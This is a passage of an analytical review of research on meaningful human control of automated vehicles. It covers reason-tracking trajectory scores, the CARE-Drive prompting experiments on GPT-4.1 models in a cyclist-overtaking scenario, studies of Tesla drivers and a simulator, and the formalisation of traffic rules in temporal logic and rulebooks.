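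3. The first factor is 1 − 0.189/0.577 = 0.673.
4. The smallest ratio of actual to ideal weight is 0.2 ÷ 0.333 = 0.6.
5. *B* is therefore 0.673 × 0.6, or about 0.40.

Leaving out the denominator gives (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 = 0.487, so their program probably omitted it. The dissertation repeats both the formula and the figure.

This slip does not affect which trajectory is chosen. *B* depends only on the weights, so for any fixed set of positive weights it multiplies all four trajectory scores by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged. For the same reason, changing the ideal weights cannot change the choice as long as they are all positive, although Suryana and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants strict legal compliance may sometimes have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights.

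If someone's weight is zero, every trajectory scores zero and the method gives no ranking. This prevents a designer from leaving a person out completely. But a designer could still use a weight of 0.001, which allows a ranking while giving that person almost no influence. To guarantee each person some influence, a designer could set a minimum weight, or require every trajectory to meet a minimum score for each person.

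The balance function affects the size of the scores in a way that could mislead. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, a trajectory that satisfied everyone perfectly would score only 0.40, so a regulator could not apply a single pass mark to vehicles with different weights. The function also penalises giving the cyclist priority, although 12 of the 17 experts who ranked the three people's intentions in the interview study put the cyclist's first.

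### Reasons that should exclude an option

A legal ban is usually meant to rule an action out, not make it less attractive. A weighted sum cannot generally do this, because a large enough gain for other people can always outweigh the loss. In the invented 20-second choice, with equal weights for the driver and cyclist, following beats overtaking only if the policymaker's weight is more than about 5.8 times each of theirs. If the same choice covers 60 seconds, the driver waits longer and the illegal part takes up a smaller share of the trajectory, so the policymaker's weight has to be about 60 times each of the others. The law's influence on the choice therefore depends on how far ahead the planner looks, which is unrelated to the law's importance.

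Suryana and colleagues concede that some people, such as police officers, may see compliance as all or nothing. Changing the policymaker's function to give 1 in the correct lane and 0 over the line would not capture this view, because the scores are averaged over the trajectory. A car that spent a fifth of its trajectory over the line would still score 0.8. To treat the line as a strict limit, the program would have to discard illegal trajectories before scoring the rest, or rank the rules by priority instead of adding up scores.

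Suryana and colleagues mention a driver who mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, which is technically illegal but arguably serves the common good. A car with a strict filter, which discards every illegal trajectory, could not do this unless someone had written an exception for it. Summing the scores would allow an illegal trajectory whenever the benefit was large enough, even if that benefit was the driver's convenience. A designer could combine the two methods by discarding illegal trajectories except in listed emergencies, then using the scores to choose among those that remain.

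Their main reply to worries about the law is that a designer can give the policymaker more weight. They add that the framework reveals tensions between people's reasons and is not an endorsement of breaking traffic rules. That description fits the separate scores reasonably well, since these show that following satisfies the policymaker and frustrates the driver. It fits the total score less well, because the total is meant to measure how well a trajectory satisfies the tracking requirement.

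The reply about transparency is stronger. Someone who knows the weights can check whether the chosen trajectory fits them. It is also possible to infer from the trajectory alone which weights might have led to it, but this inference is limited because many sets of weights lead to the same manoeuvre. The open formulas still have an advantage over a neural network that outputs only steering and speed, because anyone can calculate that touching a cyclist scores 0.20 and object to that score.

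### Later revisions and missing facts

Suryana's dissertation makes more cautious claims than *CARE-Drive* about how to use the score. In the dissertation, Suryana writes that selecting the highest-scoring trajectory serves only for evaluation and comparison, and that the results do not support direct use by regulators. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues write that the same line of work shows that selecting the trajectories that best reflect people's reasons can both evaluate and enforce alignment.

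The dissertation is also inconsistent about priorities. In its conclusions, Suryana says the safety of vulnerable road users consistently received the highest weight, followed by compliance and then efficiency. But he weighted all three people equally in the main simulation, and he says in an earlier chapter that nobody has yet built the experts' priorities into such a framework. He states other limits more plainly, including the single overtaking scenario and the lack of data on how people's satisfaction actually declines.

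The functions also omit facts that a car would need to track these reasons. The policymaker's score for compliance depends only on the car's position, so crossing a broken centre line where overtaking is legal lowers it as much as crossing a solid one. None of the three functions includes oncoming traffic either. The planner might reject a trajectory that pulled out in front of an oncoming lorry as a collision risk, but the trajectory's reason scores would be the same as on an empty road.

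## Tests of tracking in driving models and with human drivers

Scoring trajectories requires a planner that produces several to compare, but a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, may only recommend an action. CARE-Drive, a test that Suryana and colleagues published in February 2026, therefore examines such models from the outside, by changing their input. Suryana also took part in studies that used interviews and a driving simulator to investigate whether human drivers have, or feel they have, meaningful control over a partly automated car.

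### Adding reasons to the prompt

CARE-Drive reuses the scenario of the cyclist and the double solid line. The model receives a simulated image of the road, a description with speeds and distances, and an instruction to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Its answer to this prompt is the baseline decision. For the reason-augmented decision, the prompt also contains the 13 categories of reasons from the expert interviews, written as a policy. The policy always puts avoiding physical harm first and gives explicit principles for weighing legality, efficiency, comfort and the other reasons.

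The researchers compare both decisions with the experts' reference decision to overtake. They write that a clear majority of the experts recommended overtaking. The published interviews support that claim less firmly, because the experts mostly predicted what would happen, and their ranking of the three people's intentions tended to favour following.

In the first stage, prompt calibration, the researchers looked for the model and reasoning instructions that most often reproduced the reference decision. They tested GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They ran each condition 30 times because these models can answer the same prompt differently. The opposite lane was empty, and the car had been following for 24 seconds. Some prompts included instructions to reason step by step (chain of thought) or to examine the benefits and risks of both options before choosing (tree of thought).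 The table shows how many of the 30 runs ended in a decision to overtake.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Task, reasons and chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Task, reasons and tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

No model overtook without the reasons, even when given the reasoning instructions. The paper's abstract describes the test as assessing whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but its discussion disclaims any causal conclusion. The disclaimer is too cautious in one respect. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so a change from 0 to 30 out of 30 is strong evidence that the added text made the difference.

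The experiment does not show which part of the text overrode the model's habit of obeying the law. The policy presents legality as one consideration to weigh against others, and this alone might have been enough. A control prompt that gave the same permission without listing the reasons would have helped to show whether the reasons also had an effect.

The perfect scores also seem to depend on an unrelated instruction about the length of the model's explanations. According to the methods section, explanations could be any length at this stage, but according to the results section, they were limited to a few sentences. The numbers fit the second account. When the researchers repeated the scene with GPT-4.1, it overtook in 97% of runs with short explanations. With no limit, it overtook in 50% of runs under chain of thought and 77% under tree of thought.

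### Changing the scene

To choose between the two reasoning instructions, the researchers then tested GPT-4.1 in three scenes. With the tree-of-thought instruction, it overtook at the following rates.

| Scene | Explanation of any length | Explanation of a few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No other cars | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
| Car behind, none oncoming | 40% | 3% |

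They chose tree of thought partly because of its 93%, compared with 30% for chain of thought, and counted that figure as agreement with the experts. But the experts had watched a scene with an empty opposite lane, so their opinions do not support overtaking in front of an oncoming car. A gap of 8.5 seconds may well be safe, since drivers in a real-traffic study that the paper cites overtook cyclists with about 3.3 seconds to spare on average. Even so, an approaching car is no reason *for* overtaking. With unlimited explanations, the model crossed the line more often when a car was coming than when the road was empty, a pattern as hard to understand as Eric's response to ticket prices.

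The second stage, contextual evaluation, kept the oncoming car and varied five things: the time to collision, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds; whether there was a car behind; whether the passenger was in a hurry; how long the car had been following (12, 18 or 24 seconds); and the length of the explanation. This gives 120 combinations and, at 30 runs each, 3,600 decisions. Suryana and colleagues summarised them with a logistic regression:

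$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.953 + 3.015\,T + 1.330\,B - 0.872\,U - 0.049\,F - 4.184\,L$$

Here *p* is the probability of overtaking. *T* is the time to collision and *F* is the following time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *B*, *U* and *L* equal 1 if there is, respectively, a car behind, an urgent passenger or a limit on the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The table changes one factor at a time from a baseline with the shortest time to collision and following time and the other three factors at 0. The odds are the probability of overtaking divided by the probability of staying behind.

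| Change | Effect on the odds | Predicted probability of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.4% |
| Time to collision of 8.5 seconds | × 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Car behind | × 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | × 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following for 24 seconds | × 0.95, not significant | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | × 0.015 | 0.2% |

A longer time to collision raises the predicted probability of overtaking, as it should, because a longer gap makes overtaking safer. But the length of the explanation has an even larger effect, although it is no reason for or against overtaking. With 8.5 seconds to collision, asking for a short explanation lowers the predicted probability from 74.3% to 4.2%.

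The other factors are harder to judge. A car behind made overtaking more likely in this stage, but without oncoming traffic it had reduced the overtaking rate from 77% to 40%. The paper does not explain the reversal, and a good explanation is hard to think of.

Suryana and colleagues found it surprising that the model was less likely to overtake when the passenger was in a hurry, because human drivers take more risks under time pressure. But how human drivers behave is evidence about their motives. If the model should track normative reasons, the principles drawn from the expert interviews suggest that it was right not to overtake more often for a hurried passenger, though it is unclear why it overtook less.

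The lack of response to following time is more worrying, because cyclists feel at risk after about 20 seconds with a car behind them. However, the regression estimates a single effect for each factor, so it could miss opposite effects in different conditions. Overtaking became somewhat more common as following time increased when explanations were short, but with unlimited explanations, longer following times could weaken or reverse the benefit of a larger gap. The model also had no option to drop back, which would have relieved the cyclist without breaking the law.

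Only the text changed during the second stage, so the results show how the model used a stated number of seconds, not whether it could judge from an image how soon an oncoming car would arrive. A model that mistook a white truck for the sky could still do well if the text mentioned the truck.

Finally, the researchers let the model control a simulated car, limiting it to short explanations to save time. It overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind when a car was approaching. This behaviour is sensible, but the test covered only two situations. Most of the variation with context had appeared with unlimited explanations, which took almost 20 seconds on average in the scene with an oncoming car, by which time that car would probably have passed.

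### Sensitivity or obedience

CARE-Drive varies the facts by changing the scene, and varies the reasons by adding the policy to the prompt. In the earlier notation, it compares π(*x*, *r*) with π(*x*, ∅), where ∅ means that the prompt states no reasons. This is a limited test of whether decisions vary with reasons, because the reasons are either all present or all absent. A fuller variation set would include different policies, such as one that puts legality above efficiency, to check whether the model then stays behind. The second stage used only prompts with reasons, so it cannot show whether adding reasons changed how the model responded to the scene.

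A model that simply followed any policy in its prompt could have produced the same results. One test would be to add a worthless consideration to the policy, such as a preference for overtaking cyclists in yellow jackets. A model that follows any policy would act on this preference, whereas a model sensitive to good reasons would give it no weight. Another test would be to keep the policy unchanged and add a detail to the scene that the policy's writers had not anticipated, such as the cyclist holding a child's bicycle. To give that cyclist more room, the model would have to do more than follow a listed instruction.

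If a machine should track people's motivating reasons, it should do what the relevant people ask. But an obedient model does what its prompt writer asks, whoever that is. If that person gives it a bad policy, it will fail to track normative reasons, however reliably it follows instructions.

The model's explanations do little to show whether the law influenced a particular decision. Suryana and colleagues checked 360 explanations from the three scenes, and in every one the model acknowledged that crossing the line was illegal, whether it overtook or stayed behind. Earlier research that they cite found that language models can produce plausible explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer.

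They think the problem may be worse for driving models, such as Alpamayo-R1, that are trained on human explanations of recorded drives. The people who write those explanations see what a car did and then give a reason for it. A model can learn to produce similar reasons without learning to base its decisions on them.

Despite this worry, the researchers left out prompts that asked only for a decision, saying they needed the explanation to tell whether the reasons had influenced it. Comparing decisions made with and without the reasons is better evidence of influence. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision, as the effect of the explanation's length suggests.

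The results apply to three models that were already behind the state of the art. GPT-5.2 was available at the time, but the researchers excluded it because of cost and limited access. Their method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so anyone can repeat it on newer models.

### What Tesla drivers reported

The researchers interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both level 2 systems, for an average of 78 minutes and excluded four interviews held in German. The interviews concern Tesla's software from 2023 or earlier, since other papers had already used them that year. The participants were probably not typical drivers, because the researchers found them mainly through online groups for Tesla owners and Tesla had given people access to the beta partly on the basis of their safety scores.

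Two studies later analysed the interviews for evidence of meaningful human control, although the interviewers had not asked about it. Both used a program to find passages in which relevant words occurred close together, and the researchers then classified these passages by hand.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked for remarks about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. They recorded whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want, and whether the driver expressed a feeling of safety or trust. The results below are totals across the four driving tasks.

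| What the driver expressed | Reason tracked | Reason not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

The car had failed to track drivers' reasons every time they reported feeling unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 cases in which they felt safe. Feeling unsafe was therefore a more reliable sign of a tracking failure than feeling safe was of successful tracking.

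The relationship between tracking and drivers' feelings may look stronger than it is, because a single remark could determine how both are classified. For example, a driver's complaint that the car brakes too late and feels unsafe is evidence of both poor tracking and a negative feeling.

Some drivers felt safe despite a failure because they could easily correct it. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. In such cases the automation does not track the driver's reason, but the car and driver together may still do so.

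Another driver said the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers classified this as a failure to track. The car went against the driver's immediate judgement about which lane to use, but it served the driver's more distal reason, to make good progress. Whether it tracked the driver's reasons therefore depends on which level of reason one considers.

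In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) applied a different standard to four safety features. A feature fully tracked human expectations if it had worked as Tesla described, which represented the manufacturer's expectations, and if the driver expressed a feeling of safety or trust, which represented the driver's.

Lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring did so in more than 80% of the relevant remarks. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had mixed results. One driver credited emergency braking with preventing a collision when the car ahead stopped suddenly. Others reported that the system braked for no visible reason or failed to detect debris on the road. In some cases a feature worked as described but still bothered the driver, for example when it warned of a turning car 200 metres away.

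The tracking score here includes people's trust and how safe they feel, so it cannot provide independent evidence that better tracking makes people feel safer. The manufacturer's part of the standard is also easy to satisfy, since a company could improve its result by promising less.

### Drivers who relax when the car does well

For tracing, the 2025 study treated the driver as the responsible person, because Tesla's instructions do. It took three criteria from those instructions. Drivers should know to keep both hands on the wheel and stay alert, be able to correct the car, and accept responsibility for its operation.

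In interviews, 39 participants mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel, 13 mentioned driving with one hand, and 19 agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility. These figures count only the people who raised each point, so they are not estimates of how common each attitude was. Many participants were more vigilant with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot, which they trusted more, especially on motorways. One participant rested both hands under the wheel and jiggled it when the car displayed a reminder.

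Suryana and colleagues conclude that the systems did not fully satisfy either tracking or tracing. The conclusion about tracing combines two different problems, lack of understanding and carelessness. The tracing condition requires understanding, but a driver can understand the car and their own responsibility and still be careless. Someone who jiggles the wheel to remove a reminder, for example, knows the rule and is not following it. Taking the driver as the responsible person also assumes that responsibility can fairly fall on them, which tracing should help to settle.

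As drivers became more confident in the car, they became less prepared to correct it. This pattern of attention matters even if it is not strictly a failure of tracing, because better tracking in ordinary traffic could make a supervisor less useful in the rare case where the car fails. According to one of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation, an operator will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous.

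The finding is better understood as a reason not to rely on the driver as the main safeguard, since no car should be designed to seem dangerous so that its driver pays attention. In the dissertation, Suryana likewise recommends that drivers share responsibility with developers, who design the transitions between manual and automated driving, and regulators, who decide where automation is acceptable.

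### Steering together and taking turns

A simulator study from May 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, combined questionnaires with measurements of how people drove. Its 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. They wore a virtual reality headset and controlled only the steering as they travelled along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. They had to use the opposite lane to overtake slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

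The researchers compared haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time, with traded control, in which they take turns. The automation gave up control if the driver pushed hard enough, and began to resume it after the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

Each participant drove once manually and four times in each automated mode. In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the rider if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told participants that the automation was unfinished and might cause collisions.

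After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These covered whether they had sufficient control, understood the car, felt responsible, felt safe and trusted the car, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they and the car were working together. The researchers compared the ratings with behavioural measures such as reaction time, the strongest force on the wheel, and steering conflict (how strongly the driver and the automation pushed against each other).

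Under shared control, participants reacted faster to the failure, used less force, kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist and intervened more often. The differences in reaction time and intervention frequency may partly reflect different definitions in the two modes. Under shared control, a reaction or intervention began when the driver pushed against the automation, whereas under traded control it required the automation to lose authority.

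The ratings were harder to predict from behaviour. The researchers had proposed 15 links between a measure and a rating, and they confirmed one. The more the driver and automation pushed against each other, the less participants felt that the car understood them (*p* = 0.001). This result would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 tests.

The only other statistically significant link was the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Participants who reacted later to the failure felt more in control (*p* = 0.014). Perhaps they had become complacent, or a late reaction needs a larger correction, which makes the driver's influence more noticeable. This result would not remain significant after the same statistical correction, so it may also be due to chance.

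Further analysis suggested that people felt more in control when the car stayed close to the path its automation had planned. Under shared control, they also seemed to feel more in control with more steering conflict and more time in the opposite lane. The researchers had not predicted these relationships and treat them as ideas for later experiments.

The article is also cautious in comparing the ratings for the two modes. Participants rated shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the car and working together, but the researchers had no advance hypothesis about this. The version in Suryana's dissertation describes the differences as significant and concludes that shared control supports meaningful human control better. The article's more tentative wording is appropriate because the experiment was small and used simplified versions of both modes.

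### Why steering data cannot reveal tracing

Suryana concludes in the dissertation that behavioural data can show aspects of tracking during particular interactions, but that researchers cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. In a steering conflict, for example, where the driver pushes the wheel left while the automation pushes it right, the automation is probably failing to respond to the driver's immediate reason. Suryana recommends examining individual events because an average over a whole drive could hide this failure.

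Even at that level, the data cover only a small part of tracking. They show a conflict with the driver's proximal reasons but leave out the reasons of the motorcyclist, the legislator and everyone else. They also don't show whether the driver or the automation was right. If a driver steers towards a motorcyclist and the automation resists, the conflict may mean that the car is tracking the more important reason. The dissertation describes the behavioural measures as closely linked to drivers' perceived control and understanding, but this somewhat overstates the evidence, since the experiment confirmed only one of the 15 proposed links.

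For tracing, the experiment found no confirmed link between feeling responsible and either the number of interventions or how far the car departed from its planned path, though a study this small could have missed a real relationship. Behaviour alone is also unlikely to show whether the tracing condition is met, because two drivers could make the same movements while one knows that she is answerable for a collision and the other believes that only the manufacturer is. The person who satisfies the condition might even be a designer who never drives the car, in which case the evidence would have to come from interviews, training records or design documents.

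Asking people whether they feel responsible may show that they are aware of their role, but not that they understand the machine well enough or that blaming them would be fair. Participants in the simulator felt fairly responsible in both modes. The researchers infer that telling drivers about their responsibility was enough for them to accept it, even though the system's limits might have made it hard to fulfil. This is uncertain because there was no comparison group that didn't receive the instruction. If it is true, a company could make drivers *feel* responsible for crashes that they had little chance of preventing.

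### Feeling in control and being in control

According to the simulator study, feeling in control does not establish that the conditions for meaningful human control hold. The study's automation followed a recorded path and never adapted it to the driver, yet participants could still feel that it understood them. A driver who happened to like the path would have had little reason to push against it. The path satisfied this driver's reasons, but it would not have changed if those reasons had.

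A person can also have control over a car without feeling it. If a car slows near schools because a legislator wanted it to, and would behave differently if the law changed, it tracks the legislator's reasons even when the legislator isn't aware of what it is doing. Only someone interacting with the car can report whether it feels controllable, so driver questionnaires leave out many of the people whose reasons may be relevant.

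Felt control still has some value as evidence. A driver who feels the car resisting their input may have noticed a real conflict of reasons, and the Tesla interviews suggest that feelings of danger are worth investigating. Earlier research cited in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* also found that people are less likely to accept moral responsibility for an outcome if they do not feel that they caused it. A car that makes its driver feel like a passenger may therefore weaken the awareness of responsibility that tracing requires.

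A more direct test of tracking would change the driver's reasons and observe whether the car responds. Researchers could randomly ask some participants to leave motorcyclists a wide gap and others a narrow one, let them communicate this to the car, and measure whether the automation's planned path changed. They could still ask how much control people felt, but they would no longer have to use the answer as a substitute for measuring the car's response. The automation in this experiment would have planned the same path for everyone.

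## Which links have been modelled and which remain conceptual

Each of these experiments tested a small part of the tracking condition. The full condition links many kinds of facts and reasons to many components of a vehicle. For example, it links a cyclist's position to the sensors, and a society's values to the limits on where the vehicle may drive. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) mapped many of these links by extending the proximity scale from people to vehicles and roads. In their framework, distal reasons affect a vehicle through legislation and the vehicle's operational design domain, while proximal reasons affect it through the quantities its control software optimises and the limits the software must respect.

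The table sorts eight links by how far researchers have expressed them mathematically. A link counts as modelled if someone has published a function that turns the reason or fact into something the component can use. "Partly" means the function covers only part of the link or comes from research that does not deal with tracking. A conceptual link exists only in words, diagrams or symbols that nobody could calculate.

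| Link | Status | Mathematical work so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to sensing | partly | standard models of sensor error, outside research on tracking | the effect of sensor errors on reason scores |
| Other people's likely actions to prediction | partly | a weaving cyclist simulated by Calvert and Mecacci | a car that predicts the weaving |
| Operational and tactical reasons to the planner | modelled for a few tactical reasons | reason scores by Calvert and Mecacci and by Suryana and colleagues | realistic curves, and operational reasons |
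| Trip plans to routing | partly | time taken to pass one cyclist, by Calvert and Mecacci | destinations, deadlines and choice of route |
| Traffic law to the planner | partly | a score for lane position by Suryana and colleagues; temporal logic and rulebooks by other researchers | vague rules, the purposes of rules, and use in a test of tracking |
| Designers' and regulators' aims to the operational design domain | conceptual | one symbolic relation by Calvert and colleagues | units and a function |
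| Social values to any component | conceptual | none | a way to get from values to limits |
| Tracking to responsibility | conceptual | none | the amount of tracking that responsibility requires |

### From sensing to the trip plan

Engineers have long described sensing mathematically, for instance by the probability that an object is a cyclist. The models of tracking start after sensing and treat the cyclist's distance as known. Suppose a cyclist is 5 m away, but the car's sensors measure 9 m. The safety function of Suryana and colleagues then gives a score of 1 instead of 0.55, and their supervision program detects no problem. A better model would calculate the score over a range of possible distances, each with its probability.

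Prediction is similarly incomplete. In the 2020 simulation, the cyclist weaves, but the car decides using only the current gap between them and cannot anticipate the next swing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask whether a car needs to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also the person's height, age, goals and intentions. They doubt that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, is sufficient, because it assumes that people plan more rationally than they do. A cyclist who moves left could be preparing to turn or avoiding a pothole, and the car should respond differently in each case.

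The link from tactical reasons to the planner is the best developed, since several published functions model the wish to pass and the wish for room. Operational reasons have received less attention. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the car satisfies them during the overtake.

The driver's wish for a short journey is called a strategic reason, but the equations represent it only as the time taken to pass one cyclist. A real trip plan has a destination and often a deadline. If following a cyclist adds 40 seconds, a passenger with five minutes to spare still arrives on time, while one with ten seconds to spare is 30 seconds late. None of the published driver functions distinguishes between these passengers. Ordinary route planners minimise travel time, but people also want other things from a trip. Santoni de Sio and colleagues found a "huge gap" in research on how people and automated vehicles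 interact in strategic tasks, which typically involve goals that depend on values.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Engineers have expressed traffic law more precisely than any other distal reason, though mostly outside research on meaningful human control. One method is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator **G** means "at every moment" and **F** means "at some later moment". A ban on crossing solid lines becomes

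$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{solid} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{cross})$$

At every moment, if the line beside the car is solid, the car is not crossing it. Operators can also carry time limits. The formula

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{passed} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\,\text{own lane})$$

requires the car to be back in its own lane within five seconds of passing someone. A program can check such formulas against a recorded drive or a planned trajectory. In 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues in Munich formalised a set of German motorway rules in this way.

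Some versions of temporal logic also measure by how much a trajectory meets or breaks a rule. Suppose a car must stay at least 1.5 m from a cyclist, and the distance at four moments is 3.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 2.5 m. The result is the smallest distance minus the required distance, 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 m, so the car breaks the rule by 30 cm. The average distance is about 2.1 m, which would not reveal the violation, much as averaging the trajectory scores did not reveal brief dangers.

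Temporal logic suits a test of tracking because the formula for solid lines permits crossing broken ones, whereas the policymaker's score in the Delft framework treats both the same. If the law changes, engineers can replace one formula without changing the rest of the planner.

Vague rules are harder to formalise. Calvert and colleagues mention the maritime standard of "good seamanship", which nobody has defined well enough to program. A road law that requires "sufficient" distance raises the same problem, and an engineer who writes 1.5 m into a formula has interpreted the law. A formula that bans crossing a solid line also omits the purpose of the ban, so a car that follows it cannot make an exception on an empty road where the line serves no purpose unless someone has written that exception in advance.

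### Ranking rules in a rulebook

Rules can conflict, so a planner needs a way to choose which one to break. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for this. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each with a measure of how badly a trajectory violates it. When every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two trajectories on the highest rule first and moves to the next only if they are equal, rather than adding the violations together.

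Here is a small rulebook for the car behind the cyclist, with invented numbers and the most important rule on the left.

| Trajectory | 1. Collisions | 2. Shortfall from 1.5 m of room | 3. Time over the solid line | 4. Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow at a distance | 0 | 0 m | 0 s | 30 s |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Overtake widely | 0 | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |

All three trajectories avoid a collision. Rule 2 rules out squeezing past, and following ranks above the wide overtake under rule 3. No amount of delay can outweigh a violation of a higher rule, but with a weighted sum, a long enough delay could. If each second over the line adds 5 penalty points and each second of delay adds 1, overtaking totals 20 points and following totals 30, so the car overtakes. If the delay were only 15 seconds, the car would follow.

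The ranking also allows for emergencies without special exceptions. If a child runs into the lane and the car can avoid a collision only by crossing the line, the car crosses because rule 1 outranks rule 3.

A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. Suppose it ranks the cyclist's room above both the solid line and delay, but does not rank those two against each other. Squeezing past is still unacceptable, but neither following nor the wide overtake ranks above the other, so both are acceptable. This fits the idea that reasons may support a set of behaviours and not always a single best one.

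A drawback of strict ranking is that the car would drive on the wrong side of the road for a minute rather than leave the cyclist 1 cm too little room, because room for the cyclist ranks higher. Designers can soften this by ignoring very small violations, but then they have to choose the tolerance. They also have to justify the ranking, because the mathematics doesn't determine which order is right. Ranking delay above the solid-line rule, for example, would make the car overtake.

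### Operating limits, values and responsibility

Driverless metros show how much people can achieve by controlling where a machine operates, without modelling reasons mathematically. In 2018, 64 were running in 42 cities, on tracks closed to other traffic and pedestrians. Calvert and colleagues report no known major accident, injury or death caused mainly by a failure of the automation.

For road vehicles, they express the designer's aim in one line:

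$$\text{Reasons}_{\text{ADCS}} \rightarrow \text{Reasons}_{\text{Human}} + b$$

The reasons of the automated driving control system (ADCS) should approximate human reasons, with a buffer *b* added for safety, such as extra time for a handover. Nobody could calculate this in general, because reasons have no unit in which to express a buffer. In a particular case, *b* can have a unit, such as seconds. The same paper cites a finding that drivers take between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 360 m in 26 seconds, so a designer who wants to allow for the slowest drivers needs roads on which the car can foresee a handover that far ahead.

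Physical limits of this kind are comparatively easy to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention geofencing, which keeps a machine out of an area, and flight software that blocks a pilot's command if it would take the aircraft beyond safe limits. They consider the moral limits of an operational design domain the hardest to enforce. They warn that guaranteeing acceptable outcomes with a stated probability may not work in the real world. They expect these moral limits to stay blurred because people disagree about morality, and they want humans to decide when a machine should depart from them. This is reasonable advice when a supervisor has time to think, but for a car that nobody is supervising, the decision has to be made in advance.

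No one has turned social values into a working part of a vehicle model. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call it "a massive undertaking" to describe, for example, how values influence the risk that people accept. If a public authority set a limit, such as one injury per ten million overtakes, an engineer could write it into a planner as a constraint, but it is hard to derive that figure from a society's values.

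The last link, from tracking to responsibility, has no mathematical function either. A tracking score of 0.9 does not show whether a driver, a designer or nobody is responsible for a crash. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say their theory does not cover how much control responsibility requires, because that depends on further philosophical, cultural and social questions. This is a major omission, since the theory is meant to prevent responsibility gaps.

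### Missing data and prior judgements

Some of these links have not been modelled because nobody has measured the quantities a model would need. Experiments could show how quickly a cyclist's discomfort grows when a car follows, or how often a camera misses a cyclist at dusk. Measurement alone would not complete other links, because someone first has to make a value judgement.

| Decision | What data can show | What people still have to decide |
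|---|---|---|
| Whose reasons are relevant | whom an overtake affects, and how | whether the impatience of a driver further back should count |
| Weights | how people trade safety against time | how a vehicle should trade them |
| Threshold | how often a vehicle responds suitably | how often is enough |
| Variation set | how common each situation is | how much rare but grave situations should count |

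Many links need both measurement and moral judgement. Calvert and Mecacci suggest that a society might allow more freedom to a driver rushing to an emergency room than to one rushing to work. The car's navigation system could supply the destination, and researchers could estimate how many minutes faster driving saves and how much risk it adds. Those estimates would not settle whether the hospital trip justifies the extra risk.

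A modeller can replace a guessed curve for cyclists' discomfort with one measured in an experiment. But choosing how much weight to give the cyclist is a moral decision, even if the modeller describes the weight as a parameter, and it needs a justification from someone with the authority to make that decision.

### Reasons for leaving out law and values

Calvert and Mecacci excluded norms, values, moral standards and law from their simulation because of "their immense complexity". They argue that a full treatment of society's values alone would take extensive research and still capture only a small part of reality. Extending their framework further would also bring in unproven theories and abstract concepts from psychology and philosophy. They describe three general obstacles:

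1. Meaningful human control concerns a whole system of people, institutions and technology, so any model has to simplify.
2. A model needs numbers, but people agree on normative notions only to some extent, and their views change. Modellers therefore have to make arbitrary choices or use psychological measurement.
3. Control is never simply present or absent, and no theoretical maximum exists.

Their case is convincing for values in general but weaker for law. A ban on crossing a solid line is easier to formalise than a driver's impatience, for which they wrote an equation. Many traffic rules already contain numbers, and they can be stated in logic without a theory of why societies have laws. Leaving out the law also removed one of the few reasons that most people in a country can be expected to act on.

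The simulation also did not exclude values completely. Its safety score stands for a moral intention, and adding that score to the duration score gives the intention a weight. A modeller cannot avoid values by leaving out the box labelled "society". But a model can include one consequence of a value, such as a minimum gap for cyclists, without representing everything a society cares about. Calvert and Mecacci seem open to this, since they planned to study the more distal components later and challenged others to do so.

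### Degrees and pass marks

Calvert and Mecacci conclude from their third obstacle that control comes only in degrees and makes most sense in comparisons. One reason they give is that people's values and reasons nearly always conflict somewhere, so no vehicle could satisfy them all.

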